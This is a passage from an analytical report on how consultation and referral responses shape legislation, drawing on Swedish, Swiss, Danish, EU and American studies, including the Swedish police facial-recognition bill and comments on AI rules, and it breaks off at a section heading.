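The Council on Legislation criticised the November draft, according to the Centre Party, which wanted parliament to reject the bill. The party's motion, Liljeberg's *med anledning av prop. 2025/26:150*, says the Council found that the proposal went considerably further than necessary to combat serious violent crime, above all shootings and bombings. It says the Council also warned that the law would not be limited to the gravest crimes. The motion's conclusion that the proposal conflicts with the constitution is the party's own, and as an opponent of the bill, the party had reason to pick the harshest parts of the Council's opinion.

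The criticism is understandable, because the government justified the law mainly with gang violence, yet the AI Act's annex also includes drug trafficking and organised theft. The Swedish act still refers to that annex and sets the limit at crimes that can lead to four years in prison. If Liljeberg reported the Council correctly, the government did not act on the Council's main objection.

The government did make smaller changes after sending the draft to the judges of the Council on Legislation. The draft had no rule for reviewing an urgent search that the police began without a permit and ended before anyone had ruled on it. Under the act, the police must report such a search, and a prosecutor or court decides whether there were grounds for it. If there were none, the authorities must delete the data. The act also requires both the police and the Security Service to assess the effects on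 fundamental rights before they first use a system, whereas the draft required this of the police "or" the Security Service. The timing suggests that the Council prompted these changes, though officials may have found the gaps themselves.

Parliament did not change the bill. Members from three parties submitted motions with nine demands, and *Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid*, the report by the justice committee (Justitieutskottet), recommended rejecting all of them. The Left Party and the Greens wanted a safer procedure for permits and an expiry date for the law. The Greens also wanted the law to require a higher degree of suspicion than the referral had produced. The Social Democrats, the largest opposition party, recorded no reservation, and with their consent the bill would have passed in almost any form.

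The political climate favoured the bill anyway. Gang shootings had killed 23 bystanders in three years, and Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition* notes that the government was pushing several crime and immigration proposals before the September 2026 election. The referral and the Council's review were therefore the only stages at which critics had much chance of changing the wording.

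A dispute over appeals survived all these stages. Nobody can appeal when a prosecutor grants a permit. In court the prosecutor is the only party, because the law excludes the public representatives who look after people's privacy in some secret surveillance cases. Liljeberg argued that case law would therefore never clarify the law's limits. The government replied that prosecutors can appeal when a court turns them down, which allows precedents to develop. That is true, but higher courts will mostly hear about searches that a lower court thought went too far, and seldom about those it approved too easily.

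The committee also rejected the expiry date. Instead, the government plans to review the law's effects on privacy about three years after it took effect, when there should be enough searches to study. The review will start in mid-2029 at the earliest, and by then the police will probably have replaced the software that the referral bodies had in mind.

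## Whether responses change the law

Referral bodies got much of the wording they asked for in the Swedish police bill, but one bill can't show whether that is usual. Researchers have compared comments with legal texts on a far larger scale in the United States, where agencies publish both in bulk. Some of their results are encouraging and others dismal, partly because the studies don't all measure the same thing.

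### How researchers measure influence

The slowest method is to read every response, record what it asked for and check whether the final text grants it. *Policy Influence*, a study of American pressure campaigns, groups organisations that lobby together into coalitions and, for a random sample of rules, codes by hand whether each coalition got the outcome it sought. A human reader can see that an exemption for clinics with fewer than ten staff meets a request to "spare small practices", although the two share no words. But the time this takes limits how many rules a study can cover, and coders have to decide how to code requests that the government partly granted.

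A faster method, text reuse, uses software to find wording that two documents share, so it can compare thousands of bills before and after a stage of lawmaking. It measures how much of the text changed, which is a poor guide to how much the change matters. For example, cutting a reporting deadline from 90 days to 9 removes only one character. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) checked a related method, which scores how similar two sentences are, on 116 requirements from American environmental rules. The software classed 58 of them as merely edited. Fan and Yao, who judged whether a company would have to behave differently, put only 15 in that class.

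Studies of this kind disagree on how much American rules change. The law professor Leahey compared 954 proposed rules with their final versions in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, and found that 32% of the proposed obligations survived in recognisable form. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to match obligations and put the figure at 57%. In Fan and Yao's data, about 98% of proposed obligations had some counterpart in the final rule.

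The three studies cover different agencies and years, but much of the gap between their results comes from how they match obligations in the draft to those in the final text. Leahey's software looks for the same grammatical structure, so it counts an obligation that an agency thoroughly rewrote as gone. In the other two studies, 49% and 48% of obligations stayed the same, but Spangher and colleagues count most of the rest as dropped, while Fan and Yao count most of the rest as rewritten. Leahey concludes that the American procedure works more like a filter than like line-by-line editing, which may be true but could also be a product of the software.

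Researchers can also interview or survey the people involved. This can reveal influence that doesn't show in the text, such as a comment that persuaded officials to keep a clause they had meant to drop. But officials like to think of themselves as open to good arguments, and lobbyists like their clients to think that the lobbying worked, so both may overstate the influence of responses.

None of these methods solves the main problem, which is that a law can match a comment that had no effect on it. Suppose ten companies ask a ministry for a longer deadline and get it. The ministry may have agreed with them, but it may have learned from its own agency that the deadline was impossible, or have promised the finance ministry a delay weeks earlier. The companies might even have asked for the delay because they had heard it was coming. One partial check is how often the text changes where nobody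 asked for a change.

### American rules

Fan and Yao made that comparison for 36 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rulemakings between 2010 and 2022, with about 70,000 comments. They used software to extract separate obligations from the proposed rules, such as a duty to test a piece of equipment every month. This produced 12,243 obligations from 29 of the rulemakings, and they used a language model to match comments to the obligations they addressed. The agency revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, and 51.5% of the others.

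Only 168 obligations attracted that many comments. The agency revised about 116 of them, but at the ordinary rate it would have revised about 87, so the comments could explain roughly 30 revisions. That may be an overestimate, because the rules that attract the most comments may also be the ones the agency rewrites most. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the odds of revision were about 1.5 times as high for the heavily discussed ones. The margin of error ran from slightly lower odds to nearly three times as high, so the comments may have had no effect or a fairly large one.

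Most revisions concerned obligations that, as far as the software could tell, no commenter had mentioned. The agency revised about 6,300 obligations, while comments addressed only 684, so even if it had revised all of those, almost nine in ten revisions would have been to other obligations. Fan and Yao suggest other causes, including review by the White House budget office, changes of mind within the agency, legal deadlines and the threat of lawsuits.

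The true share is probably somewhat lower, because more than half of all comments to the EPA consist only of an attached file, and Fan and Yao could include only a sample of the attachments. Organisations often submit their comments this way, so some of the apparently ignored obligations may have come up in a technical annex that wasn't in the data.

The agency was also about as likely to revise an obligation whether commenters supported or opposed it. It revised 62% of the obligations that at least one commenter opposed and 68% of those that at least one supported, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Some obligations fall into both groups, which makes the comparison less clear, but an agency that simply went by the number of commenters on each side would presumably have revised more of the obligations that people opposed.

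Spangher and colleagues report more favourable results, based on 42.3 million comments to 44 agencies from 2016 to 2026. The language model judged that agencies took wording directly from 10.8% of the comments that matched provisions modified after the comment period, and from 26% of those that matched added provisions. In a further 12% and 32% of cases, respectively, the agency addressed the comment's substance in its own words.

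These percentages apply only to comments on provisions that changed, so they don't mean that a tenth of all comments succeed. People who checked a sample without seeing the labels agreed with 80% of the "direct" labels, which would lower the 26% to about 21%. A comment and a rule may also share wording because it comes from a statute, or because the agency had described the option in its proposal and asked for views on it.

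The agencies' written replies make coincidence less likely. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. The comment's wording ended up in the rule 74% of the time when the agency had agreed and 2.6% of the time when it had disagreed. In some cases, agencies may have agreed with comments that asked for what they were already planning.

Love analysed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found, according to Tran and colleagues, that about two thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Kinnard (2026), in *Why Comment?*, also counted citations, in a study of comments from members of Congress on rules proposed by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator. To its credit, the commission cited the better comments more, not those of the most powerful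 members. But citations show what the commission thought worth discussing, not necessarily what changed its mind.

Love found that a third of citations came with a change, which is close to the 36% of answered comments that agencies at least partly accepted in the data of Spangher and colleagues. Some of the comments cited without a change never sought one in the binding text. Many American comments criticize the reasoning behind a rule, such as the scientific finding it rests on, and an agency can respond by improving its explanation.

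Whether a response changes a rule depends a good deal on what it asks for. *When Will They Listen?*, published by the Mercatus Center, examined rules with a large economic impact and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify the language succeeded more than half the time, much more often than requests to change the substance. Comments on a rule's legal basis got the most detailed answers but rarely changed the policy, as one would expect if the agency's lawyers were writing those answers with court review in mind.

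In a 2024 survey by Topazian and colleagues, 115 former EPA regulators said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Regulators would probably be reluctant to say otherwise, so this is weak evidence by itself. But it fits the other findings, and it favours a procedure that sends the draft to bodies likely to have data.

Large numbers of similar comments usually achieve little, though there are exceptions. In 2022 Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older and disabled people, proposed to exclude people with Down syndrome from coverage for an Alzheimer's treatment. More than 1,000 relatives and carers, over a tenth of all commenters, wrote in to object. The agency removed the exclusion, and *A review of public comments* attributes this to the campaign. The case is convincing because the campaign made a specific request, which the agency could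 grant by deleting one condition, and the agency's decision noted that it had done so.

### Switzerland and Sweden

The clearest use of text reuse analysis in Switzerland covers the parliamentary stage, after consultation has ended. In *Legislating or rubber‐stamping?*, Gava, Jaquet and Sciarini (2021) compared about 1,700 bills adopted between 1995 and 2015 before and after parliament dealt with them. They found that parliament amended bills a fair amount, but that this varied widely between bills. Members changed a bill more if it was subject to direct democracy, ranked high on parliament's agenda or received media attention.

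Parliament rewrote bills that opponents could force to a popular vote more than other bills. This qualifies the argument that consultation settles disputes before bills reach parliament, since consultation should do most to remove opposition from such bills. But these bills also tend to be important, and parliament might have rewritten them even more without consultation.

The comparison starts with the bill that the government sends to parliament, so it leaves out whatever the government changed after the consultation. Politicians' complaints give some idea of that earlier stage. Bieri (2018), in *Das Parlament und die Vernehmlassung*, counted at least 45 motions, questions and similar requests in the Swiss parliament about the consultation procedure between 1945 and 2017. In 1963 one member complained that the tax administration had refused to give him a draft tax law because only the cantons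 and certain associations could have it. In 1971 another claimed that business groups were increasingly getting their way in legislation, citing the brewers' special tax treatment.

These members clearly believed that the responses shaped the drafts, and the government did not deny the risk of too much influence. But the members also resented sharing their role as lawmakers. After 1990 most requests were for a better procedure, such as proper deadlines for respondents. Bieri attributes this to reforms that had strengthened parliament and left its members feeling less threatened. If so, the complaints are as much evidence of parliament's confidence as of how far the drafts changed. When one member proposed abolishing the procedure in 1996, the lower house rejected the proposal by 92 votes to 42.

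*Från Remiss till Propostion* (Jogstad and Olsson, 2021) compared what six interest groups wanted in Swedish labour market policy with the government's final bills, and found that the groups had surprisingly little impact. This is limited evidence, since it comes from an undergraduate paper on a single field. Labour law is also hard for respondents to influence, because Swedish parties have argued about it for decades and a government usually knows what it wants before it asks. The result may not carry over to the definitions in an AI bill.

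Swedish bills name the referral bodies next to the government's reasons, which should make this kind of research easier, but the names can mislead much as American citations can. A ministry that has already decided to drop a clause has good reason to mention the bodies that wanted it gone, and a reader may then take their comments for the cause. To rule this out, a researcher would need to know what the ministry intended before it read the responses.

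### Whether the changes are improvements

Even if comments clearly changed the text, they could have made it worse. A ministry might accept a vague exception to please a respondent and later find that much of the industry is using it. Quality is harder to measure than influence because people disagree about what a law should achieve, so researchers rely on signs that a law is working badly.

Early amendment is an ambiguous sign that a law was poor. A new government may amend a perfectly good law, and an AI law may need changes because the technology has moved on. A law may also go unamended just because it is too weak to bother anyone. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported in 2012 that American agencies often ask for comments after issuing a rule without prior comment. If an agency then amends the rule, that could be because the rule was poor or because the agency listened to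 the comments. It would be better to count only amendments that correct mistakes present when the law passed, such as a wrong reference or a duty given to an authority without the power to carry it out.

Defeats in court are easier to count, but they mostly show whether the government followed procedure. In *American Public Gas Association v. DOE*, an appeals court threw out an Energy Department rule on energy efficiency because the department had not adequately answered comments that challenged a key assumption, and had relied on new evidence without letting anyone comment on it. The court did not have to decide whether the standard was worth its cost. Courts can therefore strike down a good rule, or leave a bad one in place because its record is in order or nobody can afford to sue. The measure is of little use for Swiss and Swedish laws, which courts can seldom or never set aside.

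Implementation failures are closer to what referral is supposed to prevent. A researcher could count the authorities that missed their starting dates, the duties that nobody could fulfil, or the times a ministry had to explain what a clause meant. But a well-drafted law with no budget will fail too, so these counts would not measure the quality of drafting alone.

On all of these measures, a simple comparison could make consultation look harmful, because governments tend to consult longest on the hardest bills, and hard bills go wrong more often. A fair test would compare bills that were about equally difficult to begin with.

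### The evidence behind the EU AI Act

The best-documented complaint that a government ignored its consultation on AI is against the European Commission. Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2022), in *Of Hypothesis and Facts*, compared the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act with the responses to two consultations it held in 2020. They concluded that the Commission had mostly followed its existing strategy, and that the consultations served to confirm it.

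The larger consultation drew 1,216 respondents. Over 37% of them thought the EU needed new legislation on AI, another 29% thought existing law might have gaps, and under 3% thought existing law was enough. About 38% agreed that new rules should be limited to high-risk systems, and 27% disagreed. According to the two researchers, most respondents preferred separate rules for each sector, but the Commission proposed one law for all sectors. They also object that the Commission started from the definition of "high-risk" in its earlier policy paper, although only 21.63% of respondents supported that definition.

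The last of these objections is weak. Only 4.52% of respondents disagreed with the definition, and 63% didn't answer the question. About 59% of those who answered agreed, so the figures show a lack of interest in the question more than a lack of support. The proposal also changed the definition. The policy paper's version depended on whether a system was used in a risky sector and in a risky way, whereas the proposal's covered safety components of certain products and a list of specific uses.

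The objection about sectors is stronger, though the researchers don't say how many respondents held this view, and they had no access to 450 attached written answers. A majority in an open consultation also proves little by itself, because anyone could take part and the percentages reflect who chose to answer. If the Commission had treated them as votes, the groups able to mobilise the most members would have decided the next consultation. A preference for sectoral rules also doesn't show which AI systems cause harm.

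The critics' stronger complaint is that the Commission did not explain how it got from the answers to the proposal. The Commission may have had good reasons for a single law. For instance, companies that sell the same software to banks and hospitals might prefer one set of rules. But unless it compares such reasons with what the respondents wrote, nobody can tell whether it weighed their views or ignored them. This is much easier to check in a Swedish bill.

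The Commission's internal drafts would help show whether responses changed the law. *A missed opportunity for public health* compared successive versions of the Commission's impact assessment for another law, on audiovisual media. The first draft referred to consultation input 26 times, the second 12 times and the final version 13 times. The first draft included public health groups' complaint that the existing rules on advertising unhealthy food were ineffective, but the second did not. Someone evidently read the complaint and later cut it, which readers could not tell from the final version alone.

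### What would settle it for AI rules

The influence of comments on AI regulation is still hard to measure in the United States. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 comments on 40 possible AI regulations or requests for information, but could not test whether the comments had any influence because many of the 40 had not led to a regulation.

Europe is a better place to look, because all 27 member states are supplementing the AI Act with national laws at about the same time but consult in different ways. A researcher could compare how many errors each country has to correct in the first few years and how often its law conflicts with the Act. The answer would be rough at best, because countries also differ in how many skilled officials they have and there are only 27 of them.

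Ministries would have to provide more detailed evidence. Before opening the responses to an AI bill, officials could write down which clauses they already planned to change. This would take an afternoon and would separate most of the changes that comments caused from those the government would have made anyway. Researchers could list every request in the responses and sort them into technical corrections and substantive changes before looking at what the government did.

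To judge quality, evaluators could show specialists each clause as it stood before and after the referral, without saying which version is which, and ask which would work better. If the specialists chose the later version no more often than chance, the referral would have changed the text without improving it. A ministry could go further by randomly choosing which chapters of a bill to send to referral bodies with specific questions, then checking whether those chapters improve more than the rest.

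Such a study would have to pool several bills. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Fan and Yao found (69% against 51.5%), it would need roughly 120 clauses that drew comments and 120 that didn't. It would need more if the clauses came from only a few laws, since a ministry willing to rewrite one clause will often rewrite nearby clauses too.

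## Whether industry dominates the responses

A ministry that often changes its drafts after consultation may still change them mostly for companies. The number of responses industry sends doesn't show whether this is happening, though people who suspect it usually cite that number. A two-page response from a federation can change a draft when the longest response, from a company, does not, because ministers fear a referendum. Who is invited, who responds, who supplies evidence and who gets the draft changed are worth examining separately, because industry's lead is much larger in some of these than in others.

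### Who gets an invitation

Swiss officials used to decide who could take part in a consultation. Bieri (2020), in *Die Verwaltung als Gatekeeper im Vernehmlassungsverfahren*, describes the administration as a gatekeeper that admits organisations to a consultation and later chooses which of their requests to recommend to the government. Until the early 1970s officials did not announce consultations publicly, so only invited bodies received the draft. Others who heard about it could ask to join, but officials turned some of them away. They told specialised associations that an umbrella organisation already represented them, and referred women's and youth parties to party headquarters. They refused Amnesty International as a "foreign organisation", although no rule mentioned where an organisation was based.

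The government has since opened consultations to everyone. In 1970 it put the political parties on the permanent list and began giving the documents to the press. It began announcing consultations in the official gazette in 1972, allowed anybody to respond in 1991, and has put the documents online since 2006. Some organisations still lack the staff to read a complex draft in time, but Bieri suspects that most of them send a shorter response or respond jointly with others.

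Interest groups also keep an older privilege alongside this open invitation. They hold many of the seats on the standing expert committees that Swiss officials must consult. *Transformations of Swiss Neo-Corporatism* (Mach, Varone and Eichenberger, 2020) counts the seats held by business associations, unions and citizen groups, such as environmental and humanitarian organisations. Between 1980 and 2010, business's share of these seats fell from 56% to 49%, the unions' share stayed at 24%, and the citizen groups' share rose from 20% to 26%. The citizen groups' share rose even though their seats fell from 151 to 98, because business lost far more seats, dropping from 417 to 183.

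The averages cover departments that differ widely. On committees attached to the economics department, business held 62% of the seats in both 1980 and 2010. Citizen groups did much better at the department for environment, transport, energy and communications, where their share rose from about 20% to 35%. Which department drafts an AI bill could therefore affect whose advice officials hear first. The count excludes temporary committees, which often write the first version of a bill.

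In Denmark, civil society organisations grew from 29% of active organisations in 1975 to 42% in 2010, according to an essay by the political scientist Anne Skorkjær Binderkrantz, but business organisations kept a large share of the seats on public boards and councils. Firms and business associations made up only 15% of the names on Sweden's referral list for the AI report. Industry's advantage in these countries seems to come more from permanent seats on such bodies than from invitations to comment.

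### Who answers

Who responds depends a good deal on how a government asks for comment. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined calls for comment on AI in three countries. Individuals made up 36% of respondents in Australia and 74% in a second country, but only one individual responded in the third. The study attributes these differences partly to how each government publicised its request and designed the consultation.

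The European Commission consults stakeholders in several formats, so they can be compared. *Countering Bias?* (Binderkrantz, Blom-Hansen and Senninger, 2019) examined the Commission's impact assessments for 368 major initiatives between 2011 and 2016 and recorded which kinds of participants each assessment mentioned.

| Share of cases in which each group took part | Open online consultation | Conference | Meeting with officials | Online consultation by invitation |
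|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Business** | 90% | 75% | 61% | 81% |
| **Public authorities** | 92% | 82% | 66% | 48% |
| **NGOs** | 66% | 51% | 34% | 24% |
| **Individual citizens** | 66% | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| **Trade unions** | 20% | 16% | 14% | 24% |

This table counts one company the same as fifty, so it shows who was missing better than who dominated. It also relies on reports by Commission officials, who have an interest in appearing to have consulted widely. Still, business was present more often than NGOs in every format, with the smallest gap in the open consultations. In the online consultations by invitation, which most resemble a referral, business took part in 17 of 21 cases and NGOs in five. With so few cases the exact figures mean little, but they suggest that sending a draft to a list of names does not protect against bias if officials mostly list companies.

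Studies that count the respondents are less favourable to the Commission. Binderkrantz and colleagues summarise two of them. Rasmussen and Carroll, in *Determinants of Upper-Class Dominance in the Heavenly Chorus* (2013), studied 220 online consultations and found that business dominated them even more than it dominates the EU's interest groups in general. Røed and Hansen studied 350 consultations and found that participation was more one-sided when a proposal was complex and less so when it attracted public attention.

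A general AI law is complex, which tends to favour industry, but also widely discussed, which tends to draw responses from others. Public attention will probably fade while the rules are still complex. Newspapers may cover the debate on whether the police can scan faces, but few will follow a later rule on how to measure a system's error rate, and most responses to that consultation will come from companies.

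Industry has already dominated the responses to American pollution rules. In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters studied 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic substances. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* recounts that regulated firms sent the vast majority of the detailed comments and also dominated the informal meetings with officials. The people the rules were meant to protect, and the groups representing them, filed only a few general comments.

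Financial stakes don't explain all participation, however. *Making Better Regulation* (Pedersen, 2021) counted the responses to 1,142 Danish bills and found an average of about 20 per bill. The committees whose bills drew the most responses consistently included those that handle business regulation, but also those for education and migration, where few companies have much at stake.

Citizens can also respond in large numbers. A Swiss consultation usually draws 50 to 150 responses, but one in 2017 on health insurance tariffs drew 13,450, many of them copies of a few model letters. According to Bieri, officials summarised each model letter as they would a single association's response and noted roughly how many copies they had received. They did not disclose how much weight they gave the copies.

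### Who supplies the evidence

The best data on AI consultations comes from the United States. Tran and colleagues searched the federal government's official gazette for notices inviting comments on AI, and kept 40, from ten agencies, that had led to a government response such as guidance or a report. These notices drew 13,698 comments. They removed comments shorter than two pages, copies from mass campaigns and files without readable text, which left 2,664.

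They then used a language model to extract the citations, including links, footnotes and entries in reference lists. To check the model, they marked up 101 comments by hand. About 80% of the citations it extracted were correct, and it found between 81% and 90% of the citations in those comments. Next they sorted the cited sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, using software rules for the easy cases. A second model searched the web to classify the remaining 2,714 citations. The researchers accepted its answer only when its reported confidence was high, which was about half the time, and classified the rest themselves. Of the 623 accepted answers they checked, 620 were right.

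Companies' comments contained fewer citations than those from every other kind of organisation. The researchers estimated that a company's comment of typical length contained about four citations, after adjusting for length, repeat commenters and differences between the notices. The table compares other commenters with companies for comments of equal length.

| Commenter | All citations | Citations of research articles |
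|---|---|---|
| **Universities** | 2.4 times as many | About 8 times |
| **Civil society organisations** | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
| **Government bodies** | 2.2 times | 5.6 times |
| **Trade associations and coalitions** | 1.7 times | About the same |
| **Individuals** | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |

The figure for government bodies could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.6. The overall differences among the first four groups are small enough to be due to chance, but all four clearly cited more than companies did.

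These figures are why Tran and colleagues see little information capture through comments alone. They are evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm officials with references, but they compare comments of equal length and so leave out the total amount of material, which was Wagner's main concern. In this data, a comment twice as long had about 2.4 times as many citations, so a company could match a university by writing twice as much. The researchers also excluded reports and other material attached to the main comment, although attachments are one way to overload an official.

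Trade associations also typically speak for industry. They cited legal sources about 3.3 times as often as individual companies did, and government documents 2.3 times as often. A company can describe its own experience and leave the legal argument to its association, so officials get both from industry.

Citations are also a poor measure of what officials learn. A developer that explains that its model gives worse medical advice in Swedish than in English may be telling the ministry something new without citing anything, while a university might support a familiar point with ten references. This study therefore does little to reduce the worry that developers hold the important facts about their systems.

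Individuals sent most of the comments the agencies received. But at least 8,327 of their comments, about 61% of all those received, were too short to contain much evidence, and the researchers dropped them. Companies were the largest group in the final set, with 709 comments.

Preprints, papers posted before peer review, made up 41.9% of the research citations, and the share did not differ reliably between kinds of commenters. Of the individual preprints cited, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed publication. Citing preprints is normal in a fast-moving field, but it means that a ministry can't rely on peer review to have caught the mistakes in the research respondents cite.

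More than half of the 779 organisations cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them, about 5%, made 54.8% of all the self-citations. They averaged about 55 each, compared with just over two for the rest. The 38 included 13 civil society organisations, ten companies, nine universities and six trade associations. The figures may be too low for companies, because the software was more reliable at identifying who wrote a research paper than who wrote a website, and companies mostly cited websites.

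Commenters also differ in what they write about. Spangher and colleagues found that, across American rules on all subjects, 63% of industry's concerns were economic and 67% of law firms' were legal or constitutional. Unions put the most emphasis on safety, at 39%. If unions don't respond to a consultation on AI at work, officials will still hear what the rule costs, but they may hear less about injuries.

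### Who gets their way

Companies could supply less evidence than others and still get the rules they want. The early American studies found little sign that companies had more influence than other commenters. But Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, analysed more than 30 rules issued between 1994 and 2001, with almost 1,700 comments, and found that business commenters had an important influence on the final rules while other commenters did not. Business also had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments.

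This is the strongest evidence that industry gains from dominating a consultation, but the rules studied are decades old and influence is still hard to measure. Businesses may have asked for changes that were easier to grant, or they may comment in the greatest numbers on rules where they have already been lobbying hard by other means.

Besides commenting, outside groups can lobby OIRA, the White House office that reviews federal rules. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New research affirms that corporate interest lobbying at OIRA holds sway* reports that Haeder and Yackee found that more lobbying there led to more extensive changes, and that the process tended to favour business. The Center campaigns for stronger regulation, so it had reason to emphasise that result.

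European research has produced a very different answer. In *Contrary to popular opinion business actors are less successful than citizen groups* (2015), Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall examined 70 European Commission proposals from 2008 to 2010 and found that business got what it wanted far less often than citizen groups did. They suggest this is because the EU has largely completed its single market, so many of its new laws protect consumers or the environment. Citizen groups tend to want such laws, while companies tend to resist them.

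If that explanation is right, the result reflects what the EU was legislating about more than how well anyone lobbied. The AI Act is the same kind of law. An AI company could fail to stop the law but win several exemptions, and researchers would call it a loser or a winner depending on which outcome they counted.

Who dominates the responses may matter less in Denmark. A study by Pedersen found that only a very small share of comments affected the bills, whoever sent them. The later *A Privileged Position?* (Binderkrantz, Christiansen and Helene Helboe Pedersen, 2014) found that comments had somewhat more effect, but this varied widely between ministries. Danish ministries consult late, on a finished draft, so companies that want to change a bill have good reason to approach the ministry before then.

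Swiss officials still control the second gate that Bieri describes. The office in charge publishes a neutral summary of the responses, but decides which requests to support in a separate, confidential recommendation to the government. Its only binding rule is to pay particular attention to the cantons on questions of implementation. Members of parliament have tried to change this more than 20 times since 1954, because they thought business associations got too much weight or other groups too little.

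The government has always defended its discretion. In a 1957 report, the former minister Rodolphe Rubattel wrote that nobody was favoured and nobody forgotten, but he considered it legitimate to give the large business associations a lot of weight because they had already settled the differences among their many members and so represented a good part of the Swiss economy. This argument is reasonable for a federation with thousands of members, but less convincing for AI, where the main developers are few and mostly foreign.

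The few studies of how officials use this discretion suggest that both the quality of the arguments and the political power of the groups making them matter. One small study found that well-reasoned requests with constructive proposals had a better chance of success. Another found that officials were fairly receptive to the federal commission for women's issues, but that the commission seemed to have little political weight compared with groups able to force a referendum.

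### Whether a duty to answer evens things out

Swedish agencies have to respond, which might offset the advantage of companies that can afford to respond. Tran and colleagues found that government bodies documented their claims much more fully than companies did, which offers some indirect support. Swedish agencies sent most of the referral responses in the 1990s, so if they document their claims as American public bodies do, much of what ministers read will be well sourced.

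But the American bodies chose to comment, presumably because they had something to say. A duty to answer also brings in agencies with little to add, such as the county board that answered the AI report in one sentence, so the average agency response will be less substantial than one would expect from these figures. A fair test would compare similar bills with and without that duty.

Public bodies that respond to a draft law don't necessarily influence it. Swiss governments have always invited the cantons to comment, yet studies from 1975 and 1999 found that cantonal responses had somewhat less effect than others. The 1975 study attributed this to the cantons' lack of expertise, weak organisation and lower political weight than national groups that could force a referendum. A 1997 parliamentary report found instead that cantons often got more weight because they commented on the whole draft.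 A duty to respond probably works better in Sweden, where the government answers agencies' comments in the bill.

Public bodies cannot fully replace the people a law affects. A hospital region that bought a diagnostic system may be reluctant to discuss patients the system has harmed. The duty to answer a referral makes up for much of industry's advantage in lawyers and staff time. It does little to offset developers' private knowledge of their models, and it does nothing for patients or benefit claimants who have no organisation to speak for them.

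### What might help

Paying weaker groups to take part is the most direct remedy. When the Commission opened its consultations to more NGOs from the mid-1980s, it also began funding some of them to balance the influence of business, and it still does. This funding should help, because access to decision-makers depends heavily on an organisation's income and staff, as the Danish political scientist Peter Munk Christiansen notes. The high participation of NGOs in the Commission's open consultations and their success in the study by Dür and colleagues are both consistent with this. But there could also be simpler explanations, namely that answering online takes few resources and that the EU was passing laws NGOs liked.

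A group may hesitate to criticise a ministry that funds it. The ministry could reduce this problem by letting an independent body choose the recipients and by paying for a response whatever its conclusion. For an AI bill, funding would do the most good if it went to groups missing from the referral list, such as organisations of patients or disabled people, and the least if it went to associations that would have responded anyway.

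A cheaper step is to combine a targeted list with a well-advertised open call. Binderkrantz and colleagues found in the Commission's data that open online consultations made it more likely that business, public authorities and NGOs would all take part, even after controlling for the subject of the proposal. This did not hold for trade unions, so a ministry should still write to them directly.

Smaller organisations may also gain influence by forming coalitions with different kinds of organisations. Maraam Dwidar's research on American coalitions, which the Niskanen Center summarises, found that agencies were especially likely to change rules for such coalitions. A patients' group, a nurses' union and a small software company that ask for the same clause may have more success than three patients' groups would.

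Rules on disclosing interests have a weaker record, at least in Switzerland. Ammann (2024), in *Regulating legislative lobbying in Switzerland*, points out that members of parliament must declare some of their ties to interest groups, but not how much they earn from them, and nobody checks the declarations. In 2022, at least 41 of the 246 members had direct or indirect ties to the tobacco industry. That year voters approved a ban on tobacco advertising aimed at the young. Although these ties were known, the upper house later weakened the implementing bill, and the lower house rejected it in February 2024.

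Disclosure might achieve more in the responses themselves, where officials still have to judge the evidence. A ministry could ask respondents to mark which of their cited sources are their own work and say who paid for the rest. A respondent could do this in minutes, while Tran and colleagues needed software and several databases to find out. Because a few organisations account for most of the self-citations, officials would quickly see which responses needed a second opinion.

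The remaining proposal is to publish how officials weighed the responses. In an official evaluation in 2011, many participants in Swiss consultations asked for this, along with a list of the resulting changes. The Swiss government usually describes the main changes when it sends a bill to parliament. It objects to going further because it says it must be free to choose between conflicting requests, but the Swedish government also makes such choices and publishes its reasons in the bill.

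Two findings suggest that this kind of openness could reduce industry's advantage. In *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, Susan Webb Yackee (2006) studied 40 American rules and found that interest groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention. The consultations Røed and Hansen studied were also less one-sided when the public took an interest. Neither study tested the effect of publishing reasons, and a ministry can always publish reasons that obscure its real ones. Publishing a list of officials' meetings with companies during the same months would make that harder, because readers could see which companies officials had met before a clause changed.

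## How much time referral takes, and whether faster methods do better

Critics already find referrals too slow, and inviting more groups and publishing reasons for each decision would make them longer. The dates of each stage in laws already passed show how much of the delay comes from asking for comments, and whether the supposedly quicker methods saved time.

### Where the time goes

Sweden's Cybersecurity Act took almost three years, counted from the government's decision to appoint an investigator to the day the act took effect.

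| Stage | Ended on | Days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inquiry** | 5 March 2024 | 376 | 36% |
| **Referral** | 28 May 2024 | 84 | 8% |
| **Drafting, including the Council on Legislation's review** | 9 October 2025 | 499 | 47% |
| **Parliament, and the wait until the act took effect** | 15 January 2026 | 98 | 9% |

The referral was the shortest of the four stages. If the ministry had skipped it and changed nothing else, the act would have taken effect in late October 2025, still a year after the EU's deadline.

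The 8% leaves out the time officials spent on the responses afterwards. The dates don't show how long that took. Counting all 499 days of drafting would raise the share to 55%, but that is certainly an overestimate.

The comment period took a somewhat larger share of the time in the two Swedish AI projects. The police law on live facial recognition took about 21 months from the start of the expert's work, including about three months (a seventh) for comments. The inquiry on the AI Act planned for about 20 months in total, of which the referral would take a sixth. The Ministry of Finance took five weeks to send out that inquiry's report for comment, whereas the Ministry of Defence had sent out the cybersecurity report within a day.

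### What American studies of delay found

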